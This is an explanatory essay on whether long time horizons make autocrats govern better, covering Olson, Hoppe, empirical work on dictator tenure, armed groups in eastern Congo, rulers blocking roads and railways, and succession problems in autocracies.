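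The argument that owning the government makes a ruler patient seems sound when it compares a hereditary king with a general who has the same powers but expects to fall within a few years. That comparison is close to Olson's own argument. Hoppe, who cites Olson, also wanted to show that monarchy exploits people less than democracy does. The step from ownership to patience is weaker than it looks because, as Slenzok (2024) points out in *Monarchy as private property government*, it is a claim about how people happen to behave, which logic alone cannot establish. He imagines a communist who drinks away the profits of his own small business but carefully guards the party's funds, and who starts saving half his pay once the revolution has made his firm public property. Similarly, a spendthrift prince with a secure throne may still seize a subject's mill and sell it.

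Slenzok's other main objection is that Hoppe treats the king as a kind of landowner and overlooks his political incentives. Absolute monarchs suppressed free speech and, Slenzok argues, fought one another at least as often as democracies have. A man managing an estate for profit would have little reason to do either. Slenzok also notes that Hoppe classes Hitler and Stalin with the democratic caretakers, because they claimed to act for a people or a class and did not own their states. This favors monarchy by counting some of the worst autocrats against democracy. *A Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Thesis on Lesser Harmfulness of Monarchy* likewise holds that a monarch's greater patience is not enough to show that he violates property less.

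Hoppe's comparison also leaves out the courts. An elected president might gain by seizing the mill, but he usually cannot where judges can overrule him. Charles I and Charles II held inheritable titles, which are supposed to make rulers more restrained, yet merchants lost money to both of them. According to Goldberg and Milchtaich, the usual explanation for the absence of large banks in Stuart England is that people did not trust the kings with their property. Parliament approved the Bank of England in 1694, five years after the Glorious Revolution placed the Crown under its control.

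## What the evidence says about long tenure and good government

Olson illustrated his theory with warlords and kings, and Hoppe argued mostly from first principles, so neither showed that rulers with longer horizons generally govern better. Testing this requires knowing how long each ruler expected to stay in power. Rulers seldom leave an honest record of that, so researchers have to infer it, usually from how long a ruler has already lasted.

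### Autocrats who have already lasted

In *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (1996), Clague, Keefer, Olson and colleagues tested whether property was safer under autocrats who had held power for longer. They classified each country in each year by whether competitive elections chose its leader and whether its legislature had real power. For each autocracy, they counted the leader's consecutive years in power. A royal family or ruling party may plan further ahead than any one leader, so they made a second count that continued when power passed peacefully within such a group. About 30 per cent of the changes of autocrat were of this kind.

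The study used six measures of how safe property and contracts were. The most original was the share of a country's money that people keep in banks rather than as notes and coins. People hold more cash when they fear that the state will seize deposits or that no court will make a bank repay them. The other measures were ratings that two firms sold to foreign investors, an index of default risk, the fall in the currency's value, and the black-market premium on foreign currency.

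The team found that property and contracts were clearly safer under autocrats who had been in power longer, after allowing for income per head and economic growth. However, the sample left out most communist countries, so long-serving rulers who abolished most private property, such as Kim Il-sung in North Korea, would not have counted against the hypothesis.

Time in power is a sensible stand-in for expected tenure only if autocrats who have lasted are likely to go on lasting. The team checked this against coups between 1948 and 1982. An autocrat faced a 32 per cent chance of a coup attempt in his first year and 20 per cent in his second. After the sixth year the chance was below 10 per cent in most years. The team's explanation was that an officer obeys if he believes the other officers will obey, and each year the autocrat survives strengthens that belief.

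The team used the logarithm of years in power, so the step from a ruler's first year to his fourth counts about five times as much as the step from his tenth to his thirteenth. Their result is therefore mainly evidence that established autocrats protect property better than newcomers, and only weak evidence that an autocrat in his thirtieth year does better than one in his fifteenth.

The measure also becomes less reliable as autocrats grow old, because their years in power increase while the time they have left shrinks. The team played this down because, according to American life tables, even an 80-year-old man can expect to live more than five more years. But under the confiscation rule, a ruler who expects only five more years would seize the mill. An old dictator who protects property probably does so because of an heir or his reputation, which years in power don't measure.

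### Good results, long tenure and survivor bias

Even if property is safer under long-serving autocrats, their long horizons may not be the reason. A ruler who protects property may last longer because his country prospers and fewer people want to remove him. Clague and colleagues thought the bias ran the other way, because an autocrat depends more on soldiers and allies than on popularity, and an insecure one may survive by seizing property to pay them. Long-serving rulers would then include successful plunderers, and the figures would understate the benefit of a long horizon. This may be true of some autocrats, but a prosperous country also provides more money for soldiers. Clague and colleagues also reported tests that allowed for the possibility that good policy lengthens a ruler's tenure.

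Survivor bias is a related problem. Suppose that 100 autocrats come to power in the same year. Half of them are capable men who protect property and have a 5 per cent chance of falling each year. The others protect nothing and have a 40 per cent chance. None of them considers his time horizon. After five years, about 39 of the capable rulers and 4 of the others are still in office. Capable rulers now make up about nine-tenths of the group, so property looks much safer under autocrats who have lasted, although no ruler has changed his conduct.

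In the same example, the average chance of falling drops from 22.5 per cent in the first year to about 8 per cent in the sixth, although no ruler has become safer. The coup figures could have fallen for the same reason. They would still be a fair guide to expected tenure, since a ruler in his sixth year is more likely to last than a new one. But they would not show that staying in power makes a ruler secure, and the traits that kept him there might also explain how he governs.

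Actual and expected tenure can also differ widely. The Shah of Iran had reigned for 37 years when he fled in January 1979, but by the previous autumn he can hardly have counted on another ten. Counting the whole length of a reign, including the years still to come, does not solve the problem, because a general who plans to rule for forty years and dies in a plane crash after two would be recorded as a short-term ruler, even if he had made long-term investments such as canals.

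Comparing the same ruler at different times removes some of these difficulties, because his talent and upbringing stay the same. But an event such as a war can still change both his prospects and his conduct. The most convincing design compares what a ruler does before and after something outside his control suddenly changes how long he can expect to stay in power. Some economists have used leaders' sudden deaths in a similar way, but this measures how much a particular leader mattered, not how far ahead he was looking.

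### Long reigns, foreign aid and hereditary rule

In *The Dictator Effect* (2012), Papaioannou and van Zanden studied Africa and the Near East and argued nearly the opposite of what Olson's team had found. They proposed that long-serving dictators become increasingly corrupt, so that growth falls, inflation rises and institutions deteriorate. They suggested that the dictator's shrinking time horizon may be the cause. This could fit Olson's theory, since an ageing dictator without an heir can expect fewer years of tax revenue.

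The explanation had changed by the time *The dictator effect* (2014) appeared in a journal, and now rested on the poor information that dictators receive and the way power changes their personality. Guaranteeing a ruler's tenure would help if the problem were his short horizon, but not if his officials hide bad news from him, because he would have the same officials and more years to act on what they told him.

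These findings may be consistent with those of Olson's team. Property may become safer in an autocrat's early years, when the danger of a coup falls fastest, and the economy may still suffer late in a long reign. Olson's team used logarithms, which gave little weight to the late years that matter most to Papaioannou and van Zanden.

Joseph Wright (2008), in *To invest or insure?*, studied the question through foreign aid, which a dictator can either invest or use to protect himself. Wright, a political scientist, argued that a dictator with a long horizon has more reason to spend aid on public goods. One with a short horizon often faces challengers, so he spends it on repression and on buying off opponents, and he has a strong incentive to put some aside for himself. Wright found that aid was associated with faster economic growth under dictators who could expect to stay in office for a long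 time, and with slower growth under those who could not.

Kilby and Kline, in a comment also titled *To Invest or Insure?*, reran the analysis and found that the positive effect of aid on growth under dictators with long horizons depended on two observations for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect under those dictators, and it still reduced growth under dictators with short horizons. Wright's data therefore give more support to the claim that insecure dictators misuse money than to the claim that secure dictators invest it. A ruler with a long horizon may still need some other reason to invest.

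Insecurity does not make every policy worse. According to LSE's *Foreign aid encourages trade liberalization when given to politically insecure leaders* (2015), aid can persuade insecure leaders to open their countries to trade, even though they may spend the aid on staying in power. Presumably they need the money enough to accept donors' conditions, so donors would have less influence over a ruler who could not lose power.

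Researchers can also study time horizons through hereditary rule, because a king with an heir has a reason to plan beyond his own death. In 2013 the political scientists Carl Henrik Knutsen and Hanne Fjelde reported that monarchies protect property better than dictatorships run by generals or parties. The economists Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol examined leaders between 1874 and 2004 and found that economic growth was higher under hereditary leaders, but only where constraints on the executive were weak. Olson's theory would predict this, since an heir should matter most where no court or parliament can restrain the ruler.

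But Besley and Reynal-Querol also found that hereditary rule was more likely to end when growth was poor. Dynasties that governed badly therefore tended to drop out of the data, which would make the remaining ones look good whatever their rulers' time horizons. Knutsen and Fjelde's comparison may have a similar weakness, because the monarchies that survived into recent decades include several with large oil revenues, and a king with oil income has less need to seize private property.

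In a 1993 study of western Europe between 1000 and 1800, the economists J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer used the size of cities as a sign of how well commerce was doing. They estimated that a region under an absolutist prince lost about 100,000 city-dwellers per century relative to a region without one, and they suggested high taxes as a possible cause. Many of these princes expected their sons to succeed them, but this evidently did not make them as good for trade as governments that had to answer to merchants or assemblies. Olson also ranked government under law above even a secure autocrat. De Long and Shleifer's study does not settle whether secure princes did better than insecure ones.

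### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Comparisons between countries start with governments that already exist, so they cannot show when a bandit chooses to settle. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied this choice in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost direct control of large areas. Local militias competed with foreign armed groups, and units of the national army ran their own protection rackets. A militia formed in 2008 eventually controlled 108 villages. It held a census to collect its monthly poll tax and charged businesses 10 per cent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the state's.

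Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites, year by year from 1995. His surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people who knew its past, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. No official archive existed, and this record is less precise than one would be, because people forget dates and may hide what embarrasses them.

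He needed changes in the value of the mines that the armed groups had not caused, so he used changes in world prices. In 2000, Sony's plans for the PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore needed to make the console. The price rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safety. Congo produces so little of the world's gold that fighting there could hardly affect the price.

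Armed groups can tax coltan more easily than gold. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in bags that armed groups can tax at roadblocks. A day's gold weighs at most ten grams, and miners hide it, sometimes by swallowing it. If armed groups settle where they can collect taxes, a higher coltan price should bring them to the mines, and a higher gold price to the villages where miners spend their earnings.

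Sánchez de la Sierra found this pattern. The coltan boom first brought fighting. The share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, against about 25 in gold areas. Armed groups then set up roadblocks at the coltan mines, taxed the loads and protected the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out, which is consistent with the groups wanting tax revenue. When the price of gold rose, groups settled in the villages, sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the food markets.

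To compare the effects, he combined taxes, protection and control by a single group into an index of settled rule. A doubling of the American coltan price raised the index at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations (a measure of how widely observations typically vary), and a doubling of the gold price raised it in gold villages by 0.33. Both effects were moderate. The groups built up their tax administrations in response to the gold boom, but during the coltan boom they dismantled tax offices and courts in the villages near coltan mines, because the ore itself brought in money and they had less use for an administration that taxed people.

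Villagers' gains depended on which armed group had settled among them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured their welfare by cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive there) and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than with no stationary bandit, and 0.32 higher under an army unit. Armed groups that served foreign interests brought no measurable gain.

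Rich villages might have attracted militias, so he also used a 2003 peace agreement under which several armed groups withdrew. He compared villages that lost their bandits because of the agreement with villages that had none before it. He estimated that living under a militia raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while the main foreign-backed group still brought no clear benefit.

The difference between militias and foreign groups doesn't fit well with Olson's account, in which a bandit's stake in what people produce is enough to make his rule better for them than anarchy. In Congo, foreign-linked groups also taxed the mines and often guarded them, yet villagers did no better under them. Sánchez de la Sierra's explanation is that militias and the army cared somewhat about the population's welfare. Militiamen often came from the area, and the army at least had a duty to protect its people.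 A group without such ties may provide order and then take most of the gain for itself.

Sánchez de la Sierra's study is also an imperfect test of horizons. A higher coltan price makes a mine worth holding for longer, but it also attracts rivals, which shortens the time any one group can expect to hold it. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), including Sánchez de la Sierra, pointed this out in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* and looked for a case in which an armed group's prospects changed while the villages' wealth did not.

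### When the army drove out the tax collectors

The FDLR, an armed group that grew out of the Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who carried out the 1994 genocide, governed most of the Basile chiefdom in South Kivu province from about 2005. It had weak ties with the Congolese and a reputation for extreme brutality, so any restraint it showed is unlikely to have come from affection for the villagers. Yet it levied poll taxes in 94 per cent of Basile's villages and tolls in 83 per cent, and it ran courts. Attacks by any armed group were about half as common there as elsewhere.

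In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched Operation Kimia II. About 30,000 troops faced at most 4,000 FDLR fighters, who retreated from the villages without a battle. By 2011 the group had lost 90 per cent of the villages it had controlled in Basile. The fighters moved into the nearby Itombwe forest, close enough to raid the people they had taxed. The government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile probably did not prompt it.

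Henn and colleagues compared changes in the FDLR's former villages with changes in other villages over the same years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups and of any event that affected both equally. The yearly chance that the FDLR attacked one of its former villages rose from 7 to 24 per cent. The yearly chance of a kidnapping in a raid rose by 24 percentage points, and that of rape by 18. The raids stayed frequent for four or five years, until the state had taken firmer control and the fighters had moved away.

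The raids seem to have been aimed at theft rather than revenge or retaking the area. Villagers mostly described thefts, attempts at conquest did not increase, and the fighters avoided villages where soldiers were present. Explaining the raids, one former fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it". Raids by other armed groups did not rise in the same villages, and FDLR factions elsewhere did not start raiding more.

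A harder objection is that the operation took away the group's income as well as its prospects, and hungry men may rob a village whether or not they expect to return. The FDLR's conduct before 2009 helps to answer this, because the group pillaged villages it did not control while taxing its own. The same group, with the same needs, therefore treated people differently according to whether it could expect to tax them again. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), also reported that pillaging in Basile declined steadily between 2005 and 2009, as the group's control became more secure.

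The sample covers only 18 villages in Basile, and a single operation changed the prospects of all of them. The sums of money are also much less certain than the change in attacks. The 2024 study estimated that an average village's yearly taxes fell from $17,902 to $10,620, with the lower sum paid informally to state officers. The 2021 version had put the FDLR's poll tax, its main source of revenue, at only about $500 per village. The rise in violence does not depend on these estimates, and it also appears in a public database of conflicts compiled by others.

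The case also suggests how long a ruler's horizon must be to restrain him. The FDLR had governed Basile for only about four years, whereas a patient ruler needed to expect more than 50 years in office to leave the mill alone. The difference may be in how much there was to take. Suppose a raid on a poor village yields goods worth two years of taxes. By the confiscation rule, a group with a discount rate of 3 per cent would prefer taxing to raiding if it expected to stay a little over two years. A mill is worth twenty years of its taxes, so a ruler must expect to stay far longer before he would rather tax it than seize it.

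Fairly modest security in power may therefore have been enough to stop gunmen from looting food and livestock. This fits the coup figures, in which the danger to an autocrat falls mostly in his first few years. There is less reason to think that further security, from his twentieth year to his fortieth, would help his subjects as much, except perhaps those who own valuable assets that yield little tax.

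### Security that no ruler has had

Olson's claim that rulers plunder what they expect to lose has good support, and the best evidence comes from Congo, where outside events changed the group's prospects. The claim that property becomes safer the longer an autocrat stays in power also has support, though survivor bias may account for some of the pattern. The evidence goes against the stronger claims that rule keeps improving the longer it lasts and that a selfish stake in the country's output is enough to make subjects better off. In Papaioannou and van Zanden's study, dictators governed worse with time, and the foreign-linked groups in Congo left villagers no better off.

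Researchers can compare rulers with a 30 per cent hazard of losing office to rulers with a 5 per cent hazard, but they have no example of a ruler whose hazard was zero.

To stay secure, the long-lasting autocrats also had to keep officers paid or relatives content, and sometimes keep the public from rioting. If they governed well partly because of these demands, the evidence would overstate the effect of a long time horizon alone.

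## Why a long horizon can also make a ruler worse

Some changes would make a country richer but its ruler easier to overthrow. A ruler with little time left risks little by allowing them, but one who hopes to reign for decades may refuse. He values both the taxes that a mill will pay over that time and the office that lets him collect them. Olson saw no conflict between the two, because he thought that whatever enriches the country also enriches its ruler.

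### The road that rebels can use

Suppose a ruler receives 10 a year from his office and has a discount rate of 3 per cent. A foreign government offers to build him a free road that would raise his income to 12. The road would also let his opponents meet and march, adding three percentage points to his hazard of losing power. By the formula used for the mill, the office is worth his yearly income divided by the sum of his discount rate and his hazard.

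If his hazard is already 20 per cent, he accepts the road because it raises the value of his office from about 43 to 46. At a hazard of 5 per cent he refuses it, because it lowers the value from 125 to 109. Patience also makes him more likely to refuse. With a hazard of 5 per cent and a discount rate of 12 per cent, he would accept the road, because he would care less about the years he might lose.

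Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, built a formal model on this idea. A ruling group pays for public investment, and each increase in investment makes it more likely that the group out of power will get a chance to take over. Under Olson's reciprocal rule, a ruler would stop spending when the last unit adds two to output, but Robinson's ruler also considers the risk of losing power. If the last unit reduces the expected value of his future power by half a unit, he stops when it adds three. The more he values the future, the more this risk matters to him and the less he invests.

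In the same model, oil and minerals make policy worse because they make office more valuable without making roads more productive. An educated population makes policy better because it raises the return on roads. Olson's result still holds where power brings so little that outsiders would not take it even if they could. Robinson also sketched a version in which public investment lasts beyond a single period. In that version, patience encourages investment, as Olson expected, but also discourages it because of the danger of losing power. Robinson left open which effect is stronger, as a question for evidence.

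Robinson's evidence comes mostly from notorious dictators. Rafael Trujillo came to control about 85 per cent of the Dominican economy, as large a stake as any ruler is likely to have, yet he avoided building roads that would connect remote villages to the modern economy. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, only about 6,000 of the 90,000 miles of road at independence remained by the late 1970s. Robinson cites scholars who concluded that President Mobutu thought a fragmented society easier to control. Roads also decay through theft and neglect, so Cameroon is the clearer case. Its first president refused to pave the road between the two largest cities because he did not want certain regions to grow too strong.

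Robinson argued that many dictators keep their armies weak because a capable army could overthrow them. This was his reply to the suggestion that a dictator might want roads for moving his troops.

Robinson argues that the Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas in Nicaragua were secure for many years, and he needs this to show that long horizons did not improve their conduct. But he also argues that they feared roads, and an entirely safe ruler would have no reason to. Both claims can be true if these rulers were safe because they kept their opponents poor and scattered. In that case, a long and quiet reign does not show that the ruler felt no threat.

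### Who blocks change and who allows it

Robinson developed the idea further with the economist Daron Acemoglu in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). They describe a political replacement effect, a ruler's fear that economic or institutional change will strengthen rivals and cost him power. They distinguish this from the fear of losing money, because a group that keeps its power can make up its losses by taxing the people who gain from a new technology. British landowners accepted industry even though it reduced the value of their land, because they kept their political position. A group that loses power cannot count on compensation, since nobody can hold the new rulers to a promise to pay it.

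In their model, citizens can replace the ruler, but doing so causes a loss that varies by chance. If he blocks a new technology, his successor will adopt it, so citizens remove him whenever the loss is smaller than the gain from the technology. If he adopts it, they remove him only if the country would be better off without him anyway. Adopting would therefore always be safer if that were the only effect, but new technology also brings upheaval and enriches new groups, which reduces the loss from removing him.

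Suppose the technology would raise output by 10 per cent and halve the average cost of removing the ruler. That cost, as a percentage of output, is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 percentage points of its average.

| Average cost of removing him | Chance of losing power if he blocks | Chance if he adopts | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50% | Adopts |
| 10 | 50% | 37.5% | Adopts |
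| 30 | 0% | 12.5% | Blocks |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | Adopts |

The weakest ruler adopts the technology because he will probably fall if he does not. The strongest adopts it because he gets a richer country to tax without risking his position. The ruler in the third row is safe as long as nothing changes, and he will not risk a one-in-eight chance of losing everything for 10 per cent more income. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that rulers are most likely to block new technology when they face little competition but still fear replacement.

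They used this to explain why industry came late to some of Europe's monarchies. According to Robinson, Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Metternich, the Habsburg chancellor, each allowed only one railway, and in 1850 Russia had 501 kilometres of track against Britain's 9,797. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austrian state feared railways would spread revolution. The tsars had some reason for such fears, since industrialisation later brought unrest in the cities and then the revolution of 1905. But Acemoglu and Robinson thought the landed aristocracy in Britain, and later in Germany, was secure enough to let industry grow.

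It is hard to tell in advance which rulers are secure. On paper, a tsar with no parliament was more secure than an English duke who had to share power with one. Acemoglu and Robinson partly answer this by pointing out that an absolute monarch also had more to lose. Still, without a separate measure of security, historians may call a ruling class entrenched only because it allowed railways.

Danger from abroad can overcome a ruler's fear of change. Russia's rulers became more willing to industrialise after losing the Crimean War, because a backward country invites invasion. But subjects don't necessarily benefit straight away. In 1931 Stalin justified his forced industrialisation by saying that the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up before its enemies crushed it, and by 1933 millions of peasants had died of hunger.

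### A dictator who stops halfway

*A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (Park 2024) models a dictator whose country's development slowly creates the people who would remove him. He divides tax revenue between himself and infrastructure. Better infrastructure creates skilled jobs, and parents educate their children to compete for them. Educated children are more likely to hold democratic values and to join protests. The dictator therefore invests heavily while the country is poor, cuts back as the middle class grows, and eventually lets the economy settle well short of full development.

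Park then compared dictators who look different numbers of periods ahead. One who considers only the next period ignores how long a road lasts and is more likely to let the economy decay. But among dictators who look at least two periods ahead, each further period lowers the level at which the economy settles. The economy grows most slowly under the dictator who looks furthest ahead, because he has the most years of rule to protect. Park regards this as the opposite of Olson's prediction and suggests that China may develop less now that Xi Jinping has extended his rule beyond the customary ten years.

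People in the model live for two periods, one as young citizens and one as parents, so a period is roughly a generation. If we take this literally, a dictator who looks two periods ahead is planning for about half a century, longer than almost any dictator has ruled. The result would then compare very long horizons with even longer ones, and it would not show that a warlord with ten years ahead of him governs better than one with twenty. Park applies the result to shorter spans, but the model gives less support for that.

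A more basic doubt is whether growth endangers dictators at all. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that hopes that growth and trade would bring democracy to China have largely faded as the government has tightened control and removed limits on the leader's power. South Korea did follow the path Park describes, growing under military rule and then becoming a democracy. But a ruler who believes he can keep power despite growth, as China's rulers have, has much less reason to hold his country back. Park's model allows for this. If education did not make people readier to protest, the dictator would either develop the country fully or let it run down, depending on the return on investment and the stability of his regime.

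### Fear of revolt

The threat of overthrow may make rulers govern tolerably, even where it also leads them to block railways. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held an extreme version of this view. He believed that public opinion decides policy in dictatorships as much as in democracies, because people vote out an unpopular democratic government and overthrow an unpopular dictator. In the long run, he wrote, "there cannot be any such thing as an unpopular system of government". He thought democracy's advantage was that it produced the same result without bloodshed.

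Mises's example, published in 1927, was Lenin, who wanted collective farms but had to let the peasants divide the land to stay in power. Caplan (2008), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, points out that Stalin began to collectivise the farms a year later and had almost eliminated private agriculture by 1933, although most Soviet citizens were still farmers and hated the policy.

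Caplan's main explanation is Olson's point about the risk to each rebel. Even if everyone knew that a united majority would win, somebody would have to act first, and a prudent dictator punishes the first to act. Caplan adds that citizens sacrifice a great deal in a revolt even when it is certain to succeed. If they expect one in ten of them to die in it, they will tolerate any misrule that seems to them less bad than a 10 per cent chance of death. Voters sacrifice very little in an election, so an elected government cannot stray nearly as far from what they want.

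Fear of revolt therefore restrains a ruler only when his misrule is severe. It may still lead him to make some concessions, such as cheap bread in the capital, where a crowd can reach the palace. The people who keep a dictator in office are usually the ones best placed to remove him.

### Supporters who can change the leader

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) models this kind of threat. The leader depends on a group of insiders, called the selectorate. Good policy benefits the insiders and everyone else except the leader, so he provides it only if they would otherwise remove him. They will remove him only if they can do so without losing power themselves.

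Suppose that each insider receives 10 a year under a bad leader, 15 under a good one, and 2 if his group loses power. If removing the leader carries a 20 per cent risk of losing power, an insider can expect 12.4 from trying, so the threat of removal is credible and the leader has reason to govern well. If the risk is 50 per cent, he can expect only 8.5, and the group puts up with the bad leader. A leader who wants to be safe will therefore try to convince his supporters that they would lose power if he did.

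Besley and Kudamatsu found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones. They also found that when leaders died of natural causes, the ruling groups in successful autocracies seemed able to choose a successor and keep power. A ruling group can have a long horizon while its leaders come and go, so these findings are consistent with the evidence that property is safer under autocrats who have lasted. The changes of leader could be partly a result of success, because a prosperous regime may find it easier to replace its leader safely.

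Insiders also need the right amount of information. Gilli and Li (2021) found that a dictator can make worse choices when his supporters are better informed about him. A bad ruler has a reason to behave well while they are unsure whether he is bad, but he loses that reason once they are sure.

### Growth as protection

Danger can also encourage investment if growth itself makes a ruler safer. This happens in a 2005 model by the economists Overland, Simons and Spagat, which Besley and Kudamatsu discuss. The dictator receives a fixed share of the country's consumption and decides how much the country consumes and how much it invests. He may be overthrown in any year, but this is less likely the more capital the country has, because he has more to offer powerful groups when the country is richer.

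A dictator who starts with little capital will probably lose power soon whatever he does, so he lets the country run down, which makes him even less safe. One who starts above a certain threshold invests, becomes safer, and invests more. Overland and his colleagues found this threshold in 429 of the 432 sets of assumptions they tried. Well above it, the dictator invested more than a benevolent planner would have, because the planner cared only about income and the dictator also invested to stay in power.

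In this model, moderate insecurity makes a ruler grow the economy faster than his subjects would choose, and the excess disappears as he becomes secure. A very safe dictator behaves almost exactly like the planner. But this result depends on the model fixing his share of consumption, so that he can become richer only if his subjects do too. A safe ruler who could also raise his share would gain by doing so, at least until higher taxes reduced his revenue.

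This conflicts with Robinson's account, and it does not easily explain rulers like Mobutu, who lasted more than thirty years while incomes fell. Each account may fit a different kind of investment. A port enriches merchants whom the ruler can favour and tax, while village roads help people he does not control. A threatened ruler would then build ports and neglect villages, and the effect on the country would depend on which it needed more.

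### Rulers who want something else

The rulers in these models mostly want income, but the question raised in Marginal Revolution was whether men like Stalin and Mao wanted income at all. The economist Ronald Wintrobe distinguished "tinpot" from totalitarian dictators. A tinpot wants to consume as much as he can and uses only enough repression to stay in office, while a totalitarian wants as much power over the population as possible. When the economy improves and people become more loyal, the tinpot can ease repression and spend the savings on himself, whereas the totalitarian uses their loyalty to extend his control.

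Even a greedy man may lose interest in revenue once he rules. In *Lecture 7*, a set of teaching notes, Caplan points out that a dictator is usually so rich, even in a poor country, that more money means little to him, and that vanity or ideological purity can easily matter more. Caplan proposes a "sociopathic bandit" who spends a nation's resources on monuments, bizarre social experiments or the murder of useful subjects. A long horizon does not restrain such a ruler in the way Olson described, because he does not mind the lost revenue.

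Thorsen (2020), in *Only In It for Power and Wealth?*, studied what dictators want. She looked for conduct that a purely selfish ruler would avoid, such as harming groups whose support he needs, helping groups that cannot help him, or stepping down voluntarily. She applied this test to three rulers in depth, then to twenty chosen at random, and used obituaries to study many more. Most dictators fell between pure self-interest and pure conviction, and she concluded that most were not predominantly self-interested. Those who had reached power by a hard route, such as guerrilla fighting, were more likely to be driven by conviction, which she attributes to there being easier ways to get rich.

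Her evidence on individuals is uneven. She argues convincingly that the Holocaust did little to help Hitler keep power. She also says Mao lived modestly, relying on an account from the year he died, but his doctor's 1994 memoir describes private villas and a special train. Obituaries probably contain more such errors, because dictators work hard on their reputations.

Conviction doesn't always make a ruler worse. Thorsen studied three rulers in detail and judged all of them sincere. Julius Nyerere damaged Tanzania's economy but united the country, Lee Kuan Yew made Singapore rich, and under Pol Pot about a quarter of Cambodia's people died. So the objection to Olson is mainly that we can infer little from a ruler's horizon until we know his aims. Many aims need money, but Pol Pot emptied the cities and abolished money itself, which no ruler would do if he mainly wanted taxes.

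### Long horizons with threats and without them

The ruler who refused the free road was likely to stay in power, but not certain to. A ruler who could not fall would accept the road. Two other projects show what else would change. A port, like the road, would raise the ruler's income from 10 to 12, but it would enrich his allies and reduce his hazard by three percentage points. Cheap bread for the capital would bring in nothing, but it would also reduce his hazard by three points by keeping the crowds quiet. The table shows how much each project would add to the value of his office, before its cost, at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

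| Project | Hazard of 20% | Hazard of 5% | Cannot fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | +3 | −16 | +67 |
| Port | +17 | +115 | +67 |
| Cheap bread | +7 | +75 | 0 |

The ruler with a 5 per cent hazard of losing power has a lot to lose, so he refuses to build the road and spends heavily on bread. The ruler who cannot fall builds both the road and the port for their revenue, but stops providing the bread. Permanent rule would therefore remove the motive for blocking growth, and also the motive for any kindness that only served to keep him in power. Subjects whose work brings in revenue might do well, while pensioners in the capital would probably do badly.

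Insiders could no longer remove a bad leader, so the discipline that Besley and Kudamatsu describe would also disappear. A ruler who wanted only revenue would still have Olson's reasons for restraint, but one with other aims would have fewer reasons to compromise on them. Thorsen expects motives to matter most where constraints are weakest.

All this assumes that the ruler is safe whatever he does, and that he believes it. If his safety depended on keeping something out of his subjects' hands, he would keep blocking anything that might give it to them. Mises thought a ruler's safety would always depend on keeping weapons from his subjects, because a minority could not withhold the better arms from the majority for ever. If the ruler doubted his safety, he would value his enormous future in office so much that he would refuse even small risks, and he might become more obstructive than any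 earlier dictator.

Permanent rule would also prolong the consequences of who happened to be in charge. Caplan calls dictatorship a gamble on the leader. He cites evidence that dictatorships grow about as fast as democracies on average but vary much more, and that growth changes lastingly when a dictator dies by accident, but not when a democratic leader does. So far, a country with a disastrous ruler has been able to expect a different one within a few decades, but under permanent rule it would keep the same one.

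## Why autocracies struggle to settle who rules next

Every dictator so far has eventually died or lost office, and somebody has had to replace him. Autocracies struggle to arrange this in advance, and Olson traced this succession problem to the definition of absolute power. A council of elders strong enough to put its candidate on the throne against any rival could also remove the present king or threaten him into obedience, so he would no longer be absolute. An absolute ruler therefore cannot let such a council exist, and when he dies nobody has the power to choose his successor and enforce the choice.

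Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, a council of senior clerics, chooses the supreme leader and may dismiss him. But candidates for the Assembly need the approval of the Guardian Council, whose members the leader appoints directly or through the head of the judiciary, so he has a large say in who might judge him. In 1985 the Assembly named Hossein-Ali Montazeri to succeed the first leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, but Khomeini forced him out in March 1989, after Montazeri had criticised mass executions of prisoners. When Khomeini died that June, the Assembly chose Ali Khamenei.

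An autocracy can settle succession if no single leader has absolute power. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, chose a new presidential candidate every six years for most of the twentieth century. It could install the next president because the sitting one always had to leave.

### What doubt about the next ruler costs

Uncertainty about the succession affects a regime long before the ruler dies. Suppose a minister receives 10 a year, the ruler has five years to live, and the minister could serve for another twenty years after that. If everyone knows who the heir is and expects him to keep the old ministers, loyalty is worth 250 to the minister. If nobody knows who will win, and the minister has only a one in four chance of keeping his post, loyalty is worth 100. A general then offers him 15 a year for all twenty-five years if he joins a coup and it succeeds. The coup has an even chance of success,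 and the minister expects to lose everything if it fails. The offer is worth about 188, so he accepts it only if there is no settled heir.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes succession in autocracies as a coordination problem. Most members of a regime would rather keep what they have than risk a fight for the throne, but they cannot agree to support the same man if they do not know who he is. Anyone who moves early gains an advantage, because the others may rally to him to avoid a longer struggle. According to figures the paper cites from the political scientist Milan Svolik, most autocrats who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and people inside the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those exits.

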